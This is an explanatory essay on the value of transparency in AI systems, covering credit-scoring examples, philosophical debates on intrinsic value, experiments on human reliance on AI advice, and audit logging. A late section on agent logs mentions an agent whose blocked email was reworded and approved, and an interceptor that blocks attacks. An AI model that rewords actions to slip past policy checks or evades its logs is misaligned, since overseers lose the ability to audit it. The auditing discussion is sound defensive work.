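# Why transparency in AI systems matters: oversight, auditability, dignity and autonomy

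## What transparency means and two ways of valuing it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is transparent when people can get and understand the information they need about it: what it does, what data it uses, who runs it and why it produced a given result. Calls for transparency have grown as automated systems have come to sort applications for credit, jobs and parole. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI made transparency one of seven key requirements for the technology, but Andrada, Clowes and Smart point out in *Varieties of Transparency* that the group did not define the word much further. People value transparency for two kinds of reason. It helps them find and correct a system's errors, and it may be part of treating those affected as people to whom an institution owes reasons.

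Suppose a woman applies for a cheap mobile phone contract. The phone company runs an automated credit check, gets a low score, and turns her down without telling her why. (A similar refusal in Austria reached the European Union's Court of Justice.) Suppose also that the refusal is correct, in that her data are accurate, the company applied its rule as written, and the rule predicts missed payments about as well as any rule could. An explanation would not uncover a mistake. Would anything still be missing without one?

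Many people feel that something would, but it is harder to say what. She does not know whether paying off a credit card would help her next time. She has only the company's word that the refusal was correct. Apart from any of this, she may feel that the company has treated her like an object.

### Transparent to whom, and for what

A system is transparent when relevant information about it is available, accessible and understandable to a given audience for a given purpose. On this definition, whether a credit-scoring system is transparent depends on what information is in question, who needs it and why.

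Each condition can fail separately. If the phone company keeps no record of how it scored the woman, the information is not available to anyone. If it keeps a record but treats it as a trade secret, or puts it where she would never look, she cannot get it. If it sends her the source code, she cannot understand it unless she is a programmer. If it sends her a readable leaflet on how credit scoring works in general, she may understand all of it and still have no answer to her question about her own case.

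Transparency therefore comes in degrees, and hardly anyone needs all of it. An engineer looking for a bug wants code and logs, while a campaign group that suspects discrimination wants refusal rates for different groups of applicants and has little use for the code.

Transparency is often confused with openness. Openness is a willingness to disclose, while transparency is a state of affairs that can arise against an organisation's will, as when an employee leaks a document, or fail to arise even when the organisation has disclosed everything. *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* (Heald, 2022) makes a related point about government. It distinguishes nominal transparency, which is apparent compliance with disclosure rules, from effective transparency, which also needs an audience able to get at the information, understand it and use it. The two can rise together for a time and then diverge,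 and Heald calls the gap between them a "transparency illusion". In Heald's example, British public accounting, the United Kingdom scores well on international measures of fiscal transparency, yet for more than 25 years its Treasury denied that it used public-private partnerships to keep liabilities off the balance sheet. In 2018 the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that this was the key motive for using them.

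The word "transparency" has other uses that can mislead. Andrada and colleagues distinguish seeing into a technology from seeing through it. A driver sees through a navigation device when she attends to the road and forgets the device, even if she has no idea how it picks a route. People who call for transparent AI mostly want to see into it. People can also become transparent themselves. *Transparent human* (2022), an article on AI in health care, describes patients who must reveal themselves to a digital health system that remains obscure to them. The woman is in much the same position with the phone company, which sees a good deal of her financial life while she sees nothing of its model.

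### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is the lack of such information, and it has three sources. The first is secrecy. A company may withhold information to protect its intellectual property or to stop applicants from gaming the score. The second is the audience's lack of expertise. Disclosure alone does not fix this, so someone has to explain the information in terms the audience understands, or an expert has to examine it for them. The third is the model's complexity. When a system has formed its own rule from large amounts of training data, even its designers may be unable to follow how it reaches a result. A company's willingness to disclose does not help much in that case, so engineers have to build a simpler model or find better tools for studying the complex one.

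Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, distinguishes secrecy from complexity, which Taylor calls algorithmic opacity, because they affect differently what one can reasonably ask. A company can start to answer questions about its reasons once it gives up secrecy, but it has less to tell if it does not understand its own model. In practice, several sources of opacity can occur together. The phone company may buy its scores from an agency that keeps its model secret, and even if the model were disclosed, the customer might be unable to read it and the agency unable to explain it fully.

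### Explaining a decision and justifying it

People in this debate often use four terms interchangeably. Disclosure is the release of information, whether or not anybody can use it. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model's internal workings produce its outputs; the word also refers to research that pursues this understanding. An explanation is an account of why a system or institution produced one result rather than another. A justification is an account of why a decision or rule is good, not of what caused it.

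The last two are the easiest to confuse. Taylor starts from the idea, common in the philosophy of science, that an event can be at least partly explained by naming a difference-maker, a factor without which the event would not have happened. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage and tells the applicant that her lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. Even if that is true, the bank might count loan history because it indicates responsible use of credit, or merely because it tends to go with being well off. The applicant needs to know which to judge whether the rule is fair. So for some purposes, people need to know why a factor counted, as well as that it made the difference.

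Even this can mean either explaining how a factor came to matter or justifying its use, and Taylor tends to mention the two together. The bank's motive, say a wish for wealthier customers, explains how the factor came to matter, but doesn't settle whether it is a good ground for refusing anyone a mortgage. A lender might also go some way towards justifying the use of its scores by showing that they are accurate and treat different groups alike, while remaining unable to explain any of them.

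### Means, ends and parts

A thing has instrumental value when it is valuable as a means to something else, such as fewer errors. The traditional contrast is with intrinsic value, which a thing has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the contrast by asking why it is good to help people in need, and then why each answer is itself good. We can ask the same questions about the phone contract. It is good for the company to explain its refusal because the woman can then check her data, and that is good because it makes her more likely to get the contract if she ought to have it. The questions must eventually stop at something whose goodness does not derive from the goodness of anything else.

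Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, objects that this contrast conflates two distinctions. The first is between final value, which a thing has as an end, and instrumental value, which it has as a means. The second is between intrinsic value, which depends on the thing's own nature, and extrinsic value, which depends on its relations to other things. In Korsgaard's best-known example, a gorgeously enamelled frying pan may be good for its own sake, even though that value depends on the role the pan plays in people's lives. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, state the resulting claim that some final values are not intrinsic.

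The distinction between being valuable in itself and being valuable for its own sake matters for transparency. An explanation is something one party gives another about a decision. If it is valuable for its own sake, that value presumably depends on those relations, so it is no objection that a sheet of paper with sentences on it is worth nothing in itself. Korsgaard also allows that people value certain things for their own sakes on condition that they are useful. One can therefore hold that a useless explanation would be worthless but that a useful one is worth more than its uses. "Intrinsic value" still customarily means the value a thing has for its own sake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia follows this usage despite Korsgaard's misgivings. The dispute over transparency is about intrinsic value in this sense.

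A thing can also have constitutive value, which means it is valuable as part of a larger good. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) draws a related distinction, separating the question of whether something has final value from the question of whether it is itself the ultimate object of concern or contributes value to some larger whole. An apology, for instance, is part of making amends, not just a means to it. Giving reasons may likewise be part of respecting a person. A means can have substitutes, but if giving reasons is part of respect, nothing else can replace it and achieve the same respect.

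Claims about rights and dignity may not be claims about value in any of these senses. Hudson's *The Value of Open Governance* lists the idea that people have a right to open government, regardless of its outcomes, among "intrinsic value" arguments. But the claim that the phone company owes the woman reasons doesn't imply that the world contains more good once she has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar distinction in its reading of Immanuel Kant, who wrote that rational beings have a dignity "above all price". On that reading, Kant was concerned with how people ought to treat such beings, which is a different question from how much value they add to the world.

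### Two procedures with identical decisions

A comparison is a better way to find out whether transparency has value beyond its usefulness than the test for intrinsic value that the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed in 1903. Moore's test is to imagine a thing existing in absolute isolation and ask whether its existence would be good. This suits an explanation badly, because with nobody to receive it and no decision to explain, it would hardly be an explanation.

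Imagine two phone companies that run the same credit model on the same applicants. Whenever one refuses somebody, so does the other. Company A sends each refused applicant a true and readable statement of what made the difference and why the company counts it. Company B sends a single line of refusal. Most people, it seems safe to guess, would think A's procedure the better one, and it is tempting to argue as follows:

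1. A and B reach the same decision about every applicant.
2. A's procedure is better than B's.
3. So A's procedure has some value other than the accuracy of its decisions.
4. So giving reasons is valuable for its own sake.

Step 3 does follow from 1 and 2, and it is worth having. Anyone who accepts 2 must give up the view that transparency matters only because it makes decisions more accurate. Step 4 does not follow. It needs the extra premise that A and B are alike in every other good, and they plainly are not. A's applicants know what to change before they apply again. Even someone who can change nothing may gain: in Taylor's example, a person whom a health insurer rejects because of a pre-existing condition can look for different insurance, or vote for a different health care system. An explanation can also help people come to terms with bad news. Planning, political action and peace of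 mind are all goods distinct from accuracy, and so far as A's letters merely bring them about, the letters are still only instruments. (Strictly, premise 1 must also hold over time. If A's applicants act on their letters and come back with better records, the two companies will soon have different applicants to decide about.)

One could try to repair the argument by removing every benefit the information could bring the applicant. Suppose she will never apply for anything again, has no plans that the information could affect, and would take no comfort from it. If B still seems to wrong her, that is some evidence for step 4, but not strong evidence. Institutions that refuse to give reasons may well have something to hide, and readers may keep suspecting this even after the example rules it out. The test could also miss a real value, because reasons may be good for their own sake only under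 ordinary conditions, as the frying pan may be only where people cook. If so, finding no value in the stripped-down case would not show that there was none in the ordinary one.

### Whether transparency is only ever a means

Heald treats transparency in government as an instrumental value, and concludes that it will have to be traded off against anonymity, confidentiality, privacy and security. The best level may therefore be less than full transparency. Heald describes an optimist and a pessimist who both expect government to work better with some transparency and worse with too much, but who disagree about how much is best. But the need for trade-offs does not by itself show that transparency is only a means, because goods that people value for their own sakes, such as freedom and security, also compete with one another.

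A more direct argument for the instrumental view of algorithmic transparency is that transparency puts people in a position to know things. On this account, knowledge is good in itself, and transparency is good because of the knowledge and other values it serves. A means can still be indispensable, and proponents of this argument defend a duty to make systems knowable, which weightier duties can override but never cancel.

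Other work does not treat transparency as good in itself. *Transparent human* presents it as an ethically neutral precondition of ethical conduct, because people may see an injustice clearly and lack the power to do anything about it. Pozen, in *Seeing Transparency More Clearly*, denies that transparency is a coherent ideal in itself or that it serves the main goals of governance in any straightforward way, and concludes that one has to study particular policies in their settings.

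Patrick Birkinshaw's chapter "Transparency as a human right" presents the opposing view in *Transparency* (Hood and Heald, 2006), the same collection that contains Heald's original chapter on instrumental value. In the debate about AI, some philosophers hold that systems nobody can explain may dehumanise the people subject to them, whatever their other effects. The two positions are closer than they seem, because someone can value transparency only for the knowledge it brings and still base the duty to inform people on respect for their agency.

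The two views differ on whether anything can substitute for an explanation. Taylor recommends that people judge opaque systems by their outcomes, for instance by whether they consistently favour the rich, as another way to pursue the goods that explanations were supposed to bring. If transparency is only a means, this is the right kind of proposal, but it may not work. Taylor grants that nobody has yet shown how information about outcomes would protect individual autonomy. If giving reasons is part of respecting a person, the phone company would still owe the woman an explanation even after a favourable report on its outcomes.

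## How transparency helps people catch a system's errors

The phone company's refusal was correct by assumption, but real scoring systems make mistakes. The most common practical argument for transparency is that a person who can see why a system gave an answer is more likely to notice when the answer is wrong. Experiments can test this argument by measuring whether explanations lead people to more correct decisions. Some philosophers reject it before any such test, because they think a system with a good enough record doesn't need to be explained.

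### The case that a reliable system is enough

Defenders of opaque AI argue that where people understand causes poorly, testing whether a method works matters more than knowing why it does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials refuted the theory. On this view, a hospital that rejects the most accurate system because nobody can explain it will miss diagnoses it could have made. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports the charge that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice", though the paper itself defends interpretability.

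In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm yields trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is dose-AI, an imagined system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right without knowing how the system calculated it.

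Reliability here requires more than a high test score. Evidence for it includes comparison with known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result is not a quirk of the model, a history of successful use, and expert judgment. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of a program that scores people's criminality from pictures of their faces. The program might do well on a technical test, but it would not count as reliable because experts know that facial structure does not predict criminality.

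Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools can do better. These tools usually run a second algorithm to describe an opaque model, and people then need a reason to trust that algorithm. Models simple enough to read directly don't have this problem. Detecting discrimination doesn't obviously require explanations either, since comparing refusal rates across groups can reveal it.

All this concerns what a doctor may believe. Durán and Jongsma don't think a reliable result settles what she should do, and they warn against following one blindly. Suppose a system detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both are putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of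 Durán and Jongsma's reasoning compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with the gap between justified belief and justified action.

Good test results can also hide a mistake about what a system is for. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The records were accurate, but hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. Using the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Defenders of reliability reply that the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that hospitals should use it only for that. To follow that advice, someone has to notice that the score doesn't show who can safely go home, which is easier when people can see how the model treats asthma.

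Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that developers don't have to choose between clinical trials and explanations. Developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison of AI systems to drugs, because an AI system may be more like a radiography machine. Hospitals let only specialists operate those machines because the machines can fail in ways that the operator has to control.

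### The accuracy of a person and a system together

Buijsman responds to the reliability argument by granting, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so what matters is the combined accuracy of the person and the system. The system's accuracy carries over to the final decision only if the person shows appropriate reliance, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

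Some arithmetic makes the point clearer. Suppose that a loan officer has a yes-or-no question to answer. She is right with chance *h*, the system is right with chance *a*, and their errors are independent. She decides first, then sees the system's answer and may switch to it if it differs from hers. She switches with chance *s* when the system is right and with chance *t* when it is wrong. There are three ways for her to end up right:

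- Both were right from the start, which has chance *ah*.
- She was wrong, the system was right, and she switched: *a*(1−*h*)*s*.
- She was right, the system was wrong, and she kept her answer: (1−*a*)*h*(1−*t*).

Her final accuracy is *ah* + *a*(1−*h*)*s* + (1−*a*)*h*(1−*t*). The results below assume she is right 70% of the time and the system 90%.

| What she does when the system disagrees | *s* | *t* | Final accuracy |
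|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Switches 30% of the time, whether it is right or wrong | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| Always switches | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Usually switches when it is right, seldom when it is wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.936 |
| Switches only when it is right | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

When *s* and *t* are equal, the sum reduces to *h* + *s*(*a*−*h*), which always lies between her accuracy and the system's, and she does no better than if she chose at random when to accept its advice. To beat the system, she has to be good at telling good advice from bad. Even if she never accepted a wrong answer, she would need to accept about 74% of the system's correct objections before her involvement did more good than harm. With a system that was right 99% of the time, she would need to accept about 98%. So as systems improve, it gets harder to defend human review on grounds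 of accuracy, unless something helps the reviewer pick out the few errors that remain.

A more accurate system can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose the bank upgrades to a system that is right 92% of the time, and the officer is so impressed that she stops checking and accepts every answer. Final accuracy is then 92%, down from the 93.6% she managed with the weaker system. Assuming that her errors and the system's are independent is also optimistic. People and systems often get the same hard cases wrong, so the person catches fewer of the system's errors.

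### What people do with accurate advice

Something like the officer's lapse seems to have happened in a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, which Buijsman describes. In it, 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system spent less time, made fewer clicks and did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one. Experience helped recruiters with the weaker system and hurt those with the stronger one, apparently because experienced people kept to their own judgment.

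Buijsman also cites a 2023 study of 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4, then a leading language model. Using GPT-4 improved their individual performance by 40% when they were inventing new products. On business problems that depended on context the model lacked, consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those who worked without it. A short training session in using the model made the drop larger, at 29% compared with 16% for consultants who used it without training.

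The models in these studies are now outdated, though the habits may well have persisted. The studies support Buijsman's point that a system's accuracy is not enough. They don't show that explanations would solve the problem, because they compared different levels of accuracy and different tasks.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, compared advice with and without explanations. Each of the 199 participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and earned extra money for correct answers. In an earlier study described in *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people working alone were right at most 62% of the time on this task, while a simple statistical model was right about 87% of the time. After judging each review, participants saw a similar model's prediction and could change their answer. About half also saw highlighting on the words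 that had counted most in the prediction, a common kind of explanation called feature importance.

Without highlighting, participants who had been wrong switched to a correct verdict 29.6% of the time, and those who had been right switched to an incorrect one 28.1% of the time, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. With highlighting, the figures were 38.9% and 30.6%. Only the first increase was significant, and only just (p = 0.05). After advice, accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points with highlighting and fell by 1.6 points without it, but neither group did significantly better than its members had done alone.

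Buijsman presents that fall, from 55.5% to 53.9%, as a case of people wasting the advice of a system that was 86% accurate. The model did score 86% overall. But Schemmer and colleagues picked the reviews so that its verdict was right exactly half the time, and a participant who followed it blindly would have scored 50%. A fairer way to put Buijsman's point is to ask what the same habits would yield if the advice really were 86% accurate. By the formula above, someone who started at 55.5% would reach about 65% without highlighting and about 68% with it, far short of the 86% available to anyone who simply followed the system. (This assumes that people would not come to trust a more accurate adviser more.)

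### Displays that made little difference

Even the small benefit in the hotel experiment is not typical. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies that tested feature-importance displays for individual predictions. Two found that the displays made reliance worse, one found no effect, and two found an improvement. Buijsman cites several more experiments in which such displays, or statements of which input changes would have produced a different result, did little or nothing to improve people's decisions. Schemmer and colleagues count one experiment, by Wang and Yin in 2021, as a partial success, while Buijsman counts it as a failure. Technical training may not help, either. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) describes a test of SHAP, a popular tool for scoring the importance of each input. The scores confused participants with advanced knowledge of mathematics and machine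 learning, who did no better than participants working without the scores.

Buijsman argues that the displays in these experiments probably failed to explain anything, so the null results are little evidence about what real understanding would achieve. Someone who understood the system should be able to predict what it would do with new inputs, and people also got no better at that. This reading is reasonable, but it means that rather few experiments support the claim that understanding helps.

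Other kinds of information may help people more than an explanation does. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzes another hotel-review experiment and separates two ways people lose accuracy: following the system too much or too little overall, and following it in the wrong cases. People shown a heatmap over the words and people told the model's accuracy did about equally well at following the system the right amount, but those told the accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it. Publishing an accuracy figure is also a form of transparency, and it takes little effort.

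However, transparency does not always help people catch errors. Buijsman reports a 2019 experiment in which people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while people told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Explanations often fail to help people catch a system's errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefits. Accepting an answer takes no effort, so an explanation will reduce overreliance (accepting wrong answers) only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. Many explanations in earlier experiments did not. For example, to check a written argument about what a passage means, a person has to read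 the passage, which is most of the work of doing the task herself.

One experiment tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was correct, and a simulated AI suggested an answer. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the proposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

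In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance on small mazes (10 squares by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). It reduced overreliance on large mazes (50 by 50), where finding the way out alone was hard. The researchers had expected an effect on the medium mazes as well. In further studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easy to follow; a highlighted line, for example, takes less effort to check than a written list of turns. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people had been able to check but had not thought it worth the effort.

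A path through a maze is an unusual explanation, though, because a person can confirm the answer without knowing how the system found it, and the experimenters gave every wrong path a visible flaw. No explanation of a credit score lets a loan officer confirm whether an applicant will repay in two years' time, but she can check narrower things, such as whether the income on file is correct and whether a factor that counted against the applicant makes sense.

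How much a doctor can check depends on the kind of data the tool uses. Cinà and colleagues note that if a tool bases a prediction on a patient's body mass index and blood glucose, and shows this, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible grounds. If the tool highlights part of a scan, she may see a kidney there, but she can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Such an explanation may reassure her because it looks like a sign of competence, but it doesn't make it easier for her to find out whether the answer is right.

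### Explanations from language models

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, but the explanation may not truthfully report how the model reached it. One early experiment, a 2024 study by Spatola that Buijsman reports, had encouraging results. People solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its accuracy fell. The explanations seem to have kept the other group more alert.

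Other experiments have found the opposite. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises one, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, in which explanations alone increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People overrelied less when the model cited sources, or when a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies they could spot. This fits the cost-benefit account, because sources and inconsistencies give readers something to check.

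Two studies from November 2026 had broadly similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined piece of advice and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice into parts. But the explanations did not measurably help participants tell correct advice from incorrect. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the formula, *s* and *t* seem to have risen together. That can improve the total when most of the advice is right, but simply asking people to trust the system might have had the same effect.

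*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares people's use of a system's explanations with their use of the evidence behind them. People who reported relying more on the system tended to use its explanations more, though the correlation was small (r = 0.26), and to use the evidence less. It is unclear whether lower reliance or use of the evidence came first, since people who already doubt a system may be more likely to look at the evidence.

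Warnings have not solved the problem either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes an experiment in which 400 people answered law-school logic questions and estimated numbers from images. The experiment tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of low-confidence words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but none generally improved appropriate reliance. Some participants grew more confident after relying on the model badly.

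### Learning from a system's reasons

Preventing an error from recurring is more useful than catching it once. Tesla's driving software has mistaken the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. The moon's shape and colour made the cause easy to guess without seeing how the software worked. Buijsman expects explanations to help developers with subtler faults, but concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to change a model's behaviour other than retraining it.

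The person using the system may also learn from it. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) make this argument for medicine in *Critical Engagement*. They use the term to mean treating a system somewhat like a colleague. A doctor examines the reasons for its recommendation and decides whether they should change her own view.

In one of their cases, a doctor plans one treatment and the system recommends another, and she can see that the recommendation is based partly on the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a genetic condition she had overlooked, and changes her plan. She could have made the same decision by deferring to an opaque system, but now she knows something that will help with her next patient. She might instead have found that the system had made a rare mistake, and kept to her plan. With an opaque system, she would have to either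 overrule something that is right more often than she is or abandon her own judgment without knowing what was wrong with it.

Explanations may be useful even when a person and an AI system agree. In one example, a nurse senses that a patient with breathing trouble is in cardiac arrest but can't say why. The system confirms the hunch and identifies the breathing pattern behind it, so the nurse learns what to watch for.

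One example of this kind of learning comes from a model that predicted how cardiac arrest patients would respond to a form of life support. The model linked the outcome to creatinine, a substance doctors measure in blood, and researchers later included creatinine in a new score for choosing patients. Robbins calls such explanations hypothesis generators. They need not be perfectly accurate, because researchers will test the hypotheses anyway. But a doctor deciding how to treat a patient seldom has time to test an explanation with a study.

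An explanation can also be useless to a doctor. For example, a system might recommend palliative care over chemotherapy and list the patient's liking for badminton as a major reason. Lim and colleagues argue that designers should build systems that give reasons doctors can use, and that doctors need training to use them.

A harder objection is that the doctor only needs a good argument for the recommendation, even if the system reached it some other way. A second AI system could write that argument. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to justify all her decisions. Patients would be wise to ignore the rhetorician, who could have defended the opposite decision just as well. The experiments with language models suggest that this is a practical worry.

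The case is weakest on whether transparency preserves skill over time. Lim and colleagues hope that transparent systems will keep doctors from losing their skills and relying too heavily on automation, and they cite the maze experiments as evidence. Participants generally worked for about twenty minutes, which is too short to show whether a doctor's skills will survive ten years of working with AI. Lim and colleagues claim only that critical engagement is a reason to prefer transparent systems, and that an opaque system's greater accuracy could outweigh it.

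### Giving opaque systems a supporting role

Buijsman proposes that institutions avoid opaque systems whose output is more or less the final decision, and look for roles that leave a person able to explain the decision without mentioning the system. The proposal does not ban opaque systems from important decisions. If such a system leads to better results despite these difficulties, Buijsman does not object to it on grounds of outcomes.

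One example is a system for diagnosing sepsis that suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than telling doctors whether a patient has the condition. The doctor then makes a diagnosis from test results she understands. Buijsman notes that this assumes doctors will remain good at judging which tests a patient needs. If they don't, they may not notice when the system fails to suggest a test the patient needs.

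Another is breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers in Sweden tried replacing one of them with an AI system that worked independently of the other, and they called a woman back for tests if either flagged her mammogram. This saved a good deal of work and found more cancers. Each reader can catch cancers the other misses. If the radiologist catches 70% of cancers, the system catches 90%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 97%, the best figure in the table above, and nobody has to judge which of the two to believe. But false alarms also add up, and if only the system flagged a woman, the hospital can't tell her much about why it called her back. It can explain her eventual diagnosis, which rests on the further tests.

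Keeping human and AI judgments separate may have wider benefits. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from many earlier experiments, including some on hotel, beer and book reviews, and found that combining independent human and AI judgments gave more accurate results than showing people the AI's advice.

Buijsman's last example is a health insurer that uses a system to score each claim. The insurer automatically pays claims that score high enough, with regular checks on the system's accuracy. Every other claim goes to an employee, who decides it without AI help. Employees approve a good share of these claims, and when they reject one, the person who examined it can explain why to a claimant who wants to contest the decision.

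The phone company could do the same. It would approve high scorers at once and pass the woman's application to an employee who had not seen her score. If the employee refused her, he or she could tell her why. But employees may be less accurate than the model. If they were right 70% of the time on these applications and the model 90%, the company would make three times as many mistakes by using employees. It could explain each mistake, but some would be refusals of people who would have paid their bills.

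## Making a system auditable with records, access and tests

The loan officer and the doctor judged one answer at a time, which misses some faults. If the phone company refuses women more often than equally reliable men, each refusal may look reasonable on its own, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. An audit is a structured, evidence-based check of a system or organisation against stated claims or standards. A system is auditable if it and its records make such a check possible, which depends largely on what people decide to record long before the audit.

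### The steps of an audit

Suppose the phone company tells its regulator that employees now decide the lower-scoring applications without seeing the scores, and an auditor wants to check.

She starts by restating the claim as "no employee opens an applicant's score before entering a decision", which evidence could contradict. She needs records of when employees opened each score and when they entered each decision. This requires access to the company's internal logs, because sending in test applications would not show her what employees had on their screens. To test the claim, she draws 200 decisions at random and compares the times. Suppose the employee opened the score first in 30 of them. The company then hides each score until the employee has entered a decision, and she draws a new sample to see whether that worked.

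An audit can fail at any of these steps. If the company had claimed only that its process was "fair", she would have had nothing to test until somebody chose a measure of fairness. If the company had not logged when employees opened scores, she could have interviewed the employees, but they might have forgotten or had reasons not to say.

### What to record beforehand

An auditor of the woman's refusal would need several kinds of record, each for a different purpose.

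| Record | What it helps an auditor find out |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from (provenance) | Whether a bad score began with a wrong entry at a credit agency |
| Model version | Whether the model under test is the one that scored her |
| Configuration, such as the cut-off score | Whether she failed because a manager had raised the cut-off |
| Inputs | Whether the system had the right facts about her |
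| Outputs | What the system recommended, as opposed to what the company did |
| Tool calls (requests to other software) | What the system looked up or changed elsewhere |
| Human approvals and overrides | Whether an employee or the system settled the matter |

Rerunning a model after a complaint can't reliably replace records of the original decision. It sometimes works for a simple scoring formula, if the company has kept the old version and the exact inputs. But the credit agency may have updated the applicant's file since then, and many language models pick their words partly at random, so a second run can differ from the first. A rerun also can't show whether an employee read the warning on the screen before clicking "refuse".

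### Agents and their logs

The problem is harder with AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database, running code or sending messages. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. The log shows the database query and the email, but not that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell normal work from an attempt to get around the rules.

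Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor must be able to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a given rule, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A log can be inadequate for establishing one of these but good for the others. For example, it may record that an agent called a database but omit the query and the data returned.

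The paper also proves a result about rules that a computer can check. Each rule needs certain fields in the log. If one of those fields is missing from every step that could have supplied it, the rule's status is undecidable, meaning the log can't show whether the rule was followed or broken. Suppose a person must approve any email containing customer data. A company might log ten million emails in great detail, but if the log has no field for approvals, nobody can use it to tell whether any of them complied. The result is not deep, as the paper acknowledges, but it means that whoever designs the log decides, perhaps without noticing, which rules anyone can enforce later.

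Logs also need protection against tampering. In an ordinary database table, anyone with the right password can change an entry without leaving a trace. An append-only log stops people from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it, so a change to one entry breaks the links that follow. Digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. These measures help show that nobody has altered a log since it was written, but they don't ensure that it was complete or accurate to begin with.

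Logging an agent's actions can add little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls, allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records were weakest on responsibility, because they showed which agent made a call but not always which person or agent had originally set the task.

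Privacy is a more serious constraint, because a full log of an agent's work with customer records is a second store of customer data. Companies have to decide how long to keep the log, who may read it and what to black out, and each deletion may remove a field that an auditor will need.

Researchers have also tried to reconstruct events when logs are missing. One method, implicit execution tracing, gives each agent's text a faint statistical pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. In tests with teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, it was right only about 22% to 24% of the time, while other methods were right at most 4% of the time. The method can't show whether an agent followed a rule. It also works only if someone built in the pattern beforehand, which makes it another kind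 of record.

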